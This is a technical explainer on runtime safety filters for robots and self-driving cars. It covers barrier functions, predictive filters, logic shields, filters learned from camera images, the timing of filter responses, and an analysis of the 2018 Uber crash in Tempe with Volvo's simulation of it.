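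A robot with several motors has many commands that satisfy the inequality. Of those within the motors' limits, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposed command. For the usual models of motion, the inequality is linear in the command, so finding this command is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

A larger α makes the filter intervene later. For a car travelling at a constant 14 m/s, the filter first brakes at a gap of 28 m with α = 1, at 21 m with α = 2 and at 16.8 m with α = 5.

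The guarantee is the same as for Simplex, but it requires a valid barrier, meaning that from every state in the safe set, the motors or brakes can deliver some command that satisfies the inequality. In the example, full braking always satisfies it because it keeps h constant. For machines with many joints and limited motors, finding a valid barrier is the hard part.

### A barrier calculated in flight

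In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) calculate the barrier while the robot moves instead of searching for a formula. They choose a fixed policy and simulate the robot following it for a few seconds from its current state. The barrier's value is the closest the simulated robot comes to breaking the requirement. The filter also calculates how the value changes with the robot's state, which it needs for the inequality.

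In the braking example, the method gives h exactly if the policy is full braking. A policy that brakes at only 3.5 m/s² also gives a valid barrier, but the filter then requires 28 m instead of 14 m to classify the car as safe, so a poor choice of policy causes false alarms rather than collisions.

The robust version repeats the simulation with different disturbances and uses the worst result. Knoedler and colleagues tested it on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, which flew random trajectories with a circular obstacle placed where collisions were most likely. They modelled the quadrotor as a point that accelerates as commanded and treated the model's error as a disturbance. Each time it ran, the filter simulated 5 s of flight in 50 steps under each of 64 disturbance sequences. It ran at 100 Hz on a laptop, so these 3,200 steps and the correction took at most 10 ms.

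The robust filter kept the quadrotor safe on all six trajectories. In the same comparison, a version that assumed the model was perfect always collided. That version could also avoid the obstacle if α was small enough, but engineers would have had to find a suitable value by trial. The comparison shows that model error mattered, but six flights without a collision are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. Knoedler and colleagues left onboard perception to future work, so the result provides no evidence about errors in detecting obstacles.

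They also simulated AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale self-driving car, on a track with random disturbances. They counted any contact with the track boundary as a crash if it stopped the car and as a collision if it didn't.

| Version | Collisions per lap | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.53 | 0.80 |
| Hand-built barrier | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Policy barrier, perfect model assumed | 1.23 | 0.12 |
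| Policy barrier, sampled disturbances | 1.13 | 0.09 |

The three filtered versions also use a modified planner, so the filter may not account for the whole improvement. Most of the improvement comes from adding any barrier, and sampling disturbances adds little. The best version still collides more than once per lap. A filter whose guarantee held would prevent these collisions.

Two approximations weaken the guarantee in practice. The filter simulates only a sample of the possible disturbances, so a worse one can still cause a collision. It also simulates only a limited time ahead. Suppose a filter simulates 1 s of full braking for a car at 14 m/s with a pedestrian 12 m ahead. The car travels 10.5 m and doesn't reach her, so the filter accepts the state. But the car is then 1.5 m from her, still moving at 7 m/s, and needs another 3.5 m to stop. In simulations of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle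 that has to balance, simulating only 5 s ahead led to unsafe runs. Simulating 10 s ahead closely approximated the true safe set, and extending this to 30 s made no visible difference.

### The predictive filter

A predictive filter searches for a whole plan instead of simulating a fixed fallback. At every step it looks for a sequence of actions that meets three conditions:

- The first action is as close as possible to the controller's proposal.
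- The predicted states meet the requirement throughout.
- The plan ends in a backup set, such as standing still.

If the filter finds a safe plan that starts with the proposed action, it passes that action. Otherwise, it sends the first action of the plan closest to the proposal. At the next step, the rest of the old plan is still available, so the filter always has at least one safe plan. Its guarantee comes from this and holds if the model is correct and the vehicle can stay in the backup set.

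In the braking example, a car that holds 14 m/s for 0.1 s at a gap of 15 m would have 13.6 m left but need 14 m to stop, so no safe plan starts with that action. The closest safe plan starts with braking at about 2 m/s² and continues with full braking.

The next table gives the car's actual acceleration, in m/s², under each of the three designs when the controller proposes to hold a speed of 14 m/s. Each row is a separate situation.

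| Gap | Simplex switch | Barrier filter, α = 2 | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 18 m | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 16 m | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 15 m | −7 | −6 | −2 |
| 14 m | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A predictive filter can find better manoeuvres than a fixed fallback, such as steering around an obstacle when braking alone wouldn't be enough, but it needs more computing time. Knoedler and colleagues point out that it may have to solve a difficult optimization problem at every step, and that the effort typically grows with the cube of the planning horizon, so planning twice as far ahead takes about eight times as long. The final step of their own filter is a quadratic program whose computing time doesn't depend on the horizon.

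In Segway simulations with disturbances, a predictive filter broke the requirement in every case. This filter was weaker than the full method because it assumed no disturbances and its plans didn't have to end in a backup set. The result shows how much the guarantee depends on these two missing features, and is weak evidence against predictive filters in general.

### Shields built from logical rules

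Some requirements concern the order and timing of events rather than distances. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a surveillance drone that flies between waypoints. Its rules include flying only between connected waypoints, leaving a restricted zone within two time steps, and reaching its landing site within ten steps once the battery is low.

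Engineers write such rules in a temporal logic, and a program turns each one into an automaton, which is a list of states and the permitted moves between them. For the restricted zone, the automaton counts how long the drone has been inside, and one of its states means the rule has been broken.

The program then treats the combined automaton as a game. One player chooses the worst possible sensor signals and controller commands, and the other player, the shield, chooses the corrected commands. The program works backward from the states that break a rule and removes every state from which the first player could force a violation. It would remove a waypoint eleven steps from the landing site, for example, because the battery might run low there. The remaining states form the safe set, and the program stores a suitable command for each.

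In operation, the shield passes every command that keeps the drone in this set. It replaces any other command, within the same clock cycle, with the most similar command that does. This guarantees that the drone never breaks the written rules, whatever the controller does, as long as the automaton matches reality. If a headwind keeps the drone from reaching the next waypoint in one step, for example, the drone may stay in the restricted zone too long even though the shield approved every command.

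After a correction, the controller may also issue commands that don't fit the vehicle's actual position. In one example, the planner orders the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone, and the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were at waypoint 12 and next orders it to fly to waypoint 13. The drone can't reach waypoint 13 directly from 15, so the shield has to intervene again. An earlier type of shield was guaranteed to stop intervening after a fixed number of steps, but Humphrey and colleagues show that no such shield exists for this mission. Their version returns to the planner's commands as soon as the planner's choices allow.

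Logical rules cause another difficulty when signals have continuous values. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from engine control, where one rule limits the error in the air-fuel ratio to 20% and another limits it to 2%. A shield that treats these limits as unrelated true-or-false statements might require an error that is both above 20% and below 2%. Wu and colleagues remove such impossible combinations while building the shield. At runtime, the shield first predicts a suitable value from the signal's recent values and checks it against the rules. It runs a slower solver only if the prediction fails the check.

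### When an assumption fails

All four guarantees hold for any controller, but they depend on several assumptions:

- The vehicle starts in the safe set.
- The filter has the correct state, or one whose error stays within a known bound.
- The model of the vehicle and its surroundings is correct, or its error stays within a known bound.
- The brakes or motors can deliver the force that the filter demands.
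- The constraint expresses the harm that engineers want to prevent.
- The filter's answer arrives in time.

The first assumption fails when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. Even a correct filter can't help once the car is outside the safe set, which is why the filter in the invented example with 100 hazards prevented only 24 of the 60 crashes behind vans.

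The table shows what happens when one of the other assumptions fails. The car drives at 14 m/s, and unless stated otherwise, the filter starts full braking when it calculates a gap of 14 m.

| Assumption that fails | What happens | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state | The sensor reports a gap 2 m too large, so the car brakes at 12 m | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |
| Correct model | A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) |
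| Enough force | Designers assumed braking at 9.8 m/s², so the car brakes at 10 m but reaches only 7 m/s² | 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
| Constraint that expresses the harm | The car stops in time, and the car behind runs into it | No impact with the pedestrian |
| Answer in time | The car brakes 0.3 s late, with 9.8 m left | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |

Engineers can protect the guarantee against bounded errors by checking the worst case. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines a filter that passes an action only if it meets every constraint in every state consistent with the measurements. If the measured gap may be 2 m too large and the brakes may provide only 4 m/s², the filter has to start braking at a measured gap of 26.5 m instead of 14 m. This prevents the first two collisions in the table, but the filter also intervenes on dry roads when the controller's action was safe.

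The method doesn't help with errors outside the bound. If a camera system doesn't detect the pedestrian at all, the error is much larger than 2 m, and the filter calculates h from the next obstacle down the road and allows full acceleration. The barrier inequality doesn't determine whether the state estimate is valid, so another component has to check that.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) tests the data it receives and doesn't start a recovery manoeuvre when a subsystem it needs has failed. Otherwise, if the navigation system wrongly reported that a level aircraft was upside down, the manoeuvre could roll the aircraft onto its back and pull it into the ground.

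A filter can allow for a delay by predicting the state at the moment its action takes effect, but only if the length of the delay is known in advance.

### Filters that judge camera images

Many learned robot policies choose actions directly from camera images, but engineers can still pass those actions through a conventional filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, describes two earlier barrier filters for such models, one that prevents collisions and one that enforces rules about the meaning of a situation.

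Collision avoidance can be written as a minimum gap in metres, but there is no practical formula for when a bag of sweets is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn both the constraint and the safe set from images. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent. A world model predicts how the latent changes with each action. A classifier, trained on images that people or a program labelled safe or failed, assigns each latent z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure.

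A further network approximates the value V, defined by

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the latent predicted after the action. V is the lowest margin ahead if the robot does its best from now on. If ℓ were the gap in the braking example, V would be h. The filter predicts the latent that the proposed action leads to and passes the action if V stays above a small threshold. Otherwise, it carries out the action with the highest value.

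In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The filter reduced the number of runs with toppled blocks from 18 to 10 out of 50, and all the other runs succeeded.

In the hardware test, a Franka robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the arm spilling sweets as it picked up the bag. The filter ran at 15 Hz. It was paired with a controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed.

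The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15, or by 63.6%. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 37 such comparisons. Without the filter, the controller often spilled about 85% of the bag, while with it all but one of the spills were below 5%. A controller that had learned to grasp the bag properly spilled a single sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make that controller worse.

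Other work changes how such filters intervene or what they guard against. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a learned value as the barrier, so the filter can correct an action slightly instead of replacing it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the constraint during operation by providing an image of what the robot should avoid. A calibrated threshold determines how similar a situation must be to that image to count as a failure.

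### What remains of the guarantee

When a filter's constraint, model and safe set are all learned, its safety proof applies only to the learned versions. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly solved value function would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

One experiment used a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An exact safe controller can avoid the obstacle from all 250 starting states tested. The controller learned from images succeeded from 240 of them, and a learned controller with access to the true state succeeded from 246. Errors in learning the safe set therefore caused some collisions even when the state and the constraint were correct.

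Gaps in the world model's training data can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on data without right turns, the filter rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses the more dangerous case, where the training data doesn't show the robot entering a failure region and the world model may therefore predict a harmless outcome for an action that leads there.

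Engineers can replace the lost guarantee with a statistical one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use conformal calibration, which sets the filter's threshold from examples not used in training. Their filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those above the threshold. They scored 598 hazardous actions and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new hazardous action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 599 scores. The chance that the filter accepts it is therefore at most 11 in 599, or 1.8%, which is below their 2% target.

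This bound holds even for a poor classifier, which has to refuse more safe actions to meet it. But the bound is much weaker than the guarantee a safe set gives. It applies to each hazardous action separately, so a controller that proposes 50 of them has a 64% chance of having at least one accepted, if the errors are independent. It also assumes that the fallback after a refusal is safe, and that hazards in operation resemble those used for calibration.

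Because the bound is an average over all hazards, a filter can also meet it while often missing one kind of hazard. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images, but the world model's encoder didn't preserve it in the latent representation. A filter using this representation accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, which was within the target, but 15.3% of those that were hazardous because of the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter never distinguished between them.

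Adding safety labels to the training of the world model changed little, and the filter still accepted 11.6% of the block hazards. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced the share of these hazards accepted to 2.9% and cut the share of safe actions refused from 30.2% to 16.1%. The separate encoder also addresses a risk that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Safe World Models*, that components that share a learned representation can fail together. If the planner and the filter both use a latent that omits the block, the planner may steer into the block and the filter may approve the action.

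Mootz and colleagues also ran a planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The first two columns of results cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal.

| Filter | Episodes with an intervention | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 50% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent | 79% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
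| Latent trained with safety labels | 81% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 57% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filters on the first two latents prevented most wall contacts, but largely by stopping the ball before it got far. With the filter on the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but the ball hit the walls more often than with the other filters. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The 2% bound doesn't strictly apply to them, because the calibration used random actions, which differ from the ones a planner proposes.

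## When the action is due before the filter has answered

A runtime filter's guarantee holds only if its answer arrives by the deadline, the last moment at which some available action can still prevent the failure. The time the filter needs, its response time, runs from when the sensors could first detect the hazard to when the corrective action takes effect.

In the braking example, the car drives at 14 m/s and needs 14 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out *d* metres ahead, the car must start braking within (*d* − 14) / 14 seconds, which is 0.43 s at 20 m and 1 s at 28 m.

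### Where half a second goes

Response time has four parts. The table splits an invented response time of 0.5 s among them.

| Part | What happens | Time | Distance at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The lidar or camera completes a scan that includes the pedestrian | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Computing | The software detects her, estimates the gap and checks the proposed action | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Confirming | The filter waits for further scans to agree | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
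| Actuating | The brakes build up force | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |

Timing only the filter's calculation would give 0.1 s, a fifth of the delay that matters to the pedestrian. An average calculation time can also be misleading, because a filter that usually takes 0.1 s may need 0.4 s on a crowded street, where pedestrians are most likely to step out.

With a response time of 0.5 s, the car travels 7 m before it brakes, so it needs 21 m in total to stop. The next table compares this with immediate braking.

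| Pedestrian steps out at | Immediate braking | Braking after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Hits her at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits her at 12.4 m/s (45 km/h) |
| 14 m | Just stops in time | Hits her at 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 18 m | Stops 4 m short | Hits her at 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 22 m | Stops 8 m short | Stops 1 m short |

Braking can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian nearer than 14 m, however fast the filter is. Between 14 and 21 m, the filter's delay causes the collision. Beyond 21 m, the car stops in time.

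The invented filter described earlier prevented 24 of 60 crashes behind parked vans, assuming it braked without delay. If half of those 24 pedestrians stepped out between 14 and 21 m ahead, a filter with a response time of 0.5 s would prevent only 12. Its coverage of this kind of hazard would fall from 40% to 20%, even though it detected every pedestrian.

A faster filter prevents more collisions only when the pedestrian steps out between 14 and 21 m ahead. Below 14 m, it still lowers the speed at impact. Driving more slowly past the van can prevent some of these closer collisions. At 10 m/s, the car travels 5 m in half a second and needs another 7.1 m to stop, so it could avoid hitting a pedestrian who stepped out 12.1 m ahead.

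### Inevitable collision states

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every available action leads to a collision. In the previous section's terms, it lies outside even the largest possible safe set. The deadline is the moment just before the car enters such a state.

Whether a collision is inevitable depends on what the car can do. At 14 m/s with a pedestrian 12 m ahead, a car that can only brake will hit the pedestrian. A car that can also swerve may need to move about 1.5 m sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², this takes 0.65 s, during which the car travels 9.2 m, so it can avoid the pedestrian if the tyres grip and the space beside the pedestrian is empty. A filter that considers only braking would still classify the collision as inevitable.

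Whether slowing down prevents a collision also depends on what the pedestrian does. If she keeps walking, slowing down may give her time to leave the car's path. A filter that assumes she will stand still does not account for this possibility.

Even when a collision is inevitable, the car should usually still brake. In the 10 m case above, immediate braking removes 71% of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. A requirement that counts only collisions does not distinguish a slower impact from a faster one, so a filter built strictly around it has no basis for choosing to brake once the deadline has passed.

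### The safe distance behind another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules introduced earlier, includes response time in its formula for the gap between two cars in a lane. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps speeding up during its response time ρ and then brakes more gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f)

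Here v is the rear car's speed, a is its maximum acceleration during the response time, and b is the braking it can be relied on to deliver. The front car has speed v_f and brakes at up to b_f.

Suppose both cars drive at 14 m/s, with a = 2, b = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s².

| Response time | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 12.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 23.1 m |
| 1 s | 34.8 m |

Each half second adds about 11 m, although the car would travel only 7 m in that time at constant speed. Most of the difference comes from the assumed acceleration, because a car that has sped up to 15 m/s needs 3.6 m more to stop.

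The value of ρ has to cover all four parts of the response time. If engineers enter 0.5 s but the car takes 1 s, it may follow at 23.1 m when it needs 34.8 m. In the worst case the formula allows for, it then hits the stationary front car at 9.6 m/s (35 km/h). Too large a value also causes problems, because a gap of 35 m at city speed encourages other drivers to cut in.

### Checking the state in which the command will apply

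A filter can allow for a known delay by predicting where the machine will be when its command takes effect. It starts from the measured state, adds the effect of the commands already sent, and checks the new command against this predicted state.

Suppose the example filter has a delay of 0.5 s and the commands already on their way hold the speed at 14 m/s. When the pedestrian is 21 m ahead, the filter predicts a gap of 14 m after the delay, so it sends the full braking command immediately. If the commands already on their way brake at 3 m/s² instead, the car will slow to 12.5 m/s during the delay, and the filter can wait to send full braking until the pedestrian is 17.8 m ahead.

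Alternatively, the filter can tighten the constraint by keeping a margin large enough for anything the car might do during the delay. If the car might be speeding up at 2 m/s², the filter has to start full braking at 23.3 m. This method needs no record of past commands, but it makes the filter intervene earlier, often unnecessarily.

Uncertainty about the delay makes the filter even more cautious. If the example filter's delay may be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 s, it has to allow for 0.5 s and brake at 21 m, when 15.4 m would often be enough. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) criticizes the common practice of guarding against every delay in a range because it causes this extra caution. The paper argues that engineers can usually measure a machine's delay fairly easily and should use the measured value. That is plausible for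 brakes and wiring, but less so for a large neural network sharing a computer with other software.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction to a barrier function filter and tests it on simulated cruise control. A car at 20 m/s tries to speed up to 24 m/s while a car 105 m ahead drives at a constant 14 m/s. The filter has to keep a safe following distance and limit acceleration and braking to 1.96 m/s². Each command takes effect 1.2 s late.

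A filter that ignored the delay reacted too late to keep the required distance and then braked harder than allowed. With prediction, the car stayed within both limits, and its speed and distance matched those of a car without delay.

The researchers then set the filter's assumed delay to 0.6 s instead of 1.2 s, and the car again came closer to the one in front than the distance limit allowed. Adding a margin that is largest near the edge of the safe set and shrinks further inside prevented this, but made the car brake earlier. These violations were not necessarily crashes, because the distance limit included the distance driven in 1.8 s plus another 3 m.

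The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The commands already sent keep the car safe until the first new one takes effect.** A pedestrian who steps out less than 21 m ahead of the example car breaks this assumption.
- **The prediction error stays within a known bound.** With a larger error, the guarantee covers only a larger set that includes some unsafe states.
- **Some command satisfies both limits.** Keeping the distance may require harder braking than the other limit permits. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition that engineers can use to check for this conflict.

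Prediction is also easier here than in traffic because the front car holds a constant speed. If that car braked at 8 m/s² throughout the 1.2 s, a filter that assumed a constant 14 m/s would overestimate the gap by 5.8 m, even if it had an exact value for its own delay.

Engineers may know an upper limit for the delay without knowing the delay itself. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes a filter that checks the state the machine is predicted to reach if it holds a proposed command for a fixed number of steps. In a simple simulation with a delay of one step, the machine stayed within its position and speed limits when the filter predicted further ahead than the delay. The method applies to linear models, in which doubling a command doubles its effect.

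### A filter with limited computing time

The delay can also come from the filter's own calculation. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) study a filter that needs up to 0.05 s to find a safe command. The machine keeps following the old command during that time, and when the new command is ready, the machine is no longer in the state the filter used to calculate it.

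The filter tightens the barrier inequality so that a new command will still satisfy it 0.05 s later. It also starts each calculation early enough that the old command stays safe until the new one is ready.

To save computation, the filter calculates only when necessary. A running total grows while the safety margin is thin and triggers a calculation when it reaches a threshold. A second total grows while the command being applied differs too much from the one the controller requests.

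The test was a 120-second simulation of one spacecraft approaching another. The approaching spacecraft had to keep its position and speed within a set region around the target.

| Filter | Left the safe region | Broke the barrier inequality | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Regular, ignores the delay | No | Yes | 2,401 |
| Regular, tightened | No | No | 2,401 |
| Tightened, calculates when triggered | No | No | 142 |

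Triggering cut the number of calculations by 94%. Of the 142 that remained, only 4 were for safety, and the other 138 brought the command closer to the controller's. Each calculation could still take 0.05 s, so triggering reduces total computation but doesn't shorten the response time.

The benefit of tightening is less clear from this test. The filter that ignored the delay violated the inequality slightly, but the spacecraft never left the safe region. The case for tightening therefore depends on the proof, which assumes exact knowledge of the state, a known limit on computing time, and thrusters strong enough to satisfy the tighter constraint.

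The last assumption limits how slow the filter may be. The required margin grows in proportion to the computing time, but the largest margin the thrusters can support is fixed. By arithmetic from Ogri and colleagues' figures, the guarantee no longer holds if a computation takes more than about 0.057 s, only 14% longer than the time they allowed.

No amount of tightening helps if the computing time has no known upper limit. Engineers then need another safeguard, such as a safe plan the car can follow while the check is still running.

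### The price of making sure

Confirming is the only one of the four parts of response time that engineers add on purpose. Suppose each scan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing an obstacle that isn't there. If the filter brakes only after three scans in a row show an obstacle, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to one in a billion. At ten scans a second, the two extra scans take 0.2 s, during which a vehicle moving at 14 m/s travels 2.8 m.

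Real errors are often not independent. A reflection from a metal sign may appear in every scan until the car has passed it. Three scans are then hardly better evidence than one, and the car still loses the 2.8 m.

Smoothing the measurements can also make the filter brake too late. If a filter averages the gap over the last 0.4 s while the car approaches at 14 m/s, the average is 2.8 m larger than the true gap. The filter brakes when the average reaches 14 m, but the pedestrian is then only 11.2 m away, and the car hits her at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) proves more generally that a machine can cross the boundary of its safe set while the smoothed measurement still looks safe.

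Leaving the measurements unsmoothed also causes problems, because noise can make the filter's commands jump about or exceed what the motors can deliver. Malik instead builds the smoothing into the barrier inequality, with an allowance for the lag. In his simulations, this kept every run safe and cut the variation in the commands by over 99% compared with a conventional barrier filter.

A car can also brake gently while it confirms an alarm. If the example car brakes at 3 m/s² during the 0.2 s this takes, it stops in 15.6 m instead of 16.8 m. A false alarm then causes a brief slowdown rather than an emergency stop.

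### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline here summarizes the one in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

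| Time before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | about 44.8 mph | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
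| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The system predicts a bicycle in the car's path and recognizes an emergency |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact. The vehicle had slowed slightly before the emergency because its planned route turned right at the next junction.

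The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. Most of the delay was in computing, as the system took 4.4 s from the first detection to recognize the emergency. Every time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict a path, the predicted path ran along the next lane. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

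Uber added the next delay deliberately because, it told the NTSB, false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when the second began. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

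After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

These rules had a serious flaw because the waiting period began only when avoiding the collision already required more braking than the system would use. If the obstacle was real and stayed in the car's path, the required braking could only rise during the wait. Calculated from the NTSB's speeds, the braking needed to stop before the point of impact rose from about 8.4 m/s² to about 46 m/s² during the one-second wait. The system would therefore never brake hard for such an obstacle, which in effect left these emergencies to the operator.

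The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before the impact and up about 1 s before it. The alert came 0.2 s before the impact, too late for any human to brake. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

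### What earlier braking could have done

The speeds in the next table were calculated for this report and are not NTSB findings. At the speeds the NTSB reports, the car was about 22.3 m from the point of impact when the system recognized the emergency. The calculation assumes that the pedestrian was still in the car's path when it reached her.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Actual | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
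| From 1.2 s before impact, up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| From 1.2 s before impact, 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph (28 km/h) |
| From 1.2 s before impact, 0.92 g at once | No impact, the car stops 1 to 2 m short |
| From 0.2 s before impact, 7 m/s² at once | about 37 mph (60 km/h) |

The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. The car therefore could not have avoided the collision within the limits set in Uber's software, though it might just have done so by braking as hard as the car and road allowed. A 0.1 s delay in the brakes would have used up that margin.

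The limit on how fast braking could increase also had a large effect. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², so the vehicle slows about as much as if it had waited 0.7 s and then braked fully. The 35 mph figure assumes that braking builds up from zero. If it builds up from the slowdown already under way for the turn, the impact speed is about 30 mph (49 km/h).

Removing only the one-second wait would have changed little, because the system still wouldn't have braked hard for a collision it couldn't prevent. Keeping the wait but allowing hard braking after it would have cut the impact speed by 2 mph at most. Uber had to change both rules to get most of the benefit.

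To stop in time within the software's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 s before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 3.4 s before that point, so better tracking might have prevented the crash even with those cautious limits.

The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back an action may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are likely. It criticized Uber for combining this delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften an impact, and for having too few other safeguards. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It also gradually removed the one-second wait and allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

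### Volvo's simulation

The XC90 had a factory-fitted runtime filter, an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module had no way to prioritize between braking commands from two systems.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done. It used video from the car to create 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and, with no response from the driver, started braking 1.4 s before impact.

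The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In the 17, it slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path, which is why the simulated results are better than one would expect from stopping distances alone.

Volvo's system started braking only 0.2 s before Uber's recognized the emergency. The more important difference is that Volvo's braked at once. The simulation is good evidence that a useful intervention was still physically possible even 1.4 s before impact.

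The simulation is weaker evidence that the real system would have intervened. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, although the pedestrian was crossing at night. According to the NTSB, the system could handle pedestrians when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, and this car was going slightly faster. The variations were not a random sample of what might have happened, so 17 out of 20 doesn't mean an 85% chance of avoiding the crash. The simulation also didn't measure false alarms, which Uber's one-second wait was meant to reduce and which also occur with emergency braking in production cars.

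Physical tests partly make up for this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model, the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult dummy at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

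When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

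## Fallback actions prepared in advance

A car can wait for a slow check if it will still have a safe way out when the check finishes. To keep that option, it has to leave a longer gap or drive more slowly.

Suppose the example car's camera shows an object in its lane. It may be an empty bag, which the car can drive over, or an injured person. The onboard software can't tell which, but a larger model can within K seconds. The car may wait for the answer if some sequence of actions for the next K seconds breaks no requirement and leaves the car able to complete any fallback the check might select.

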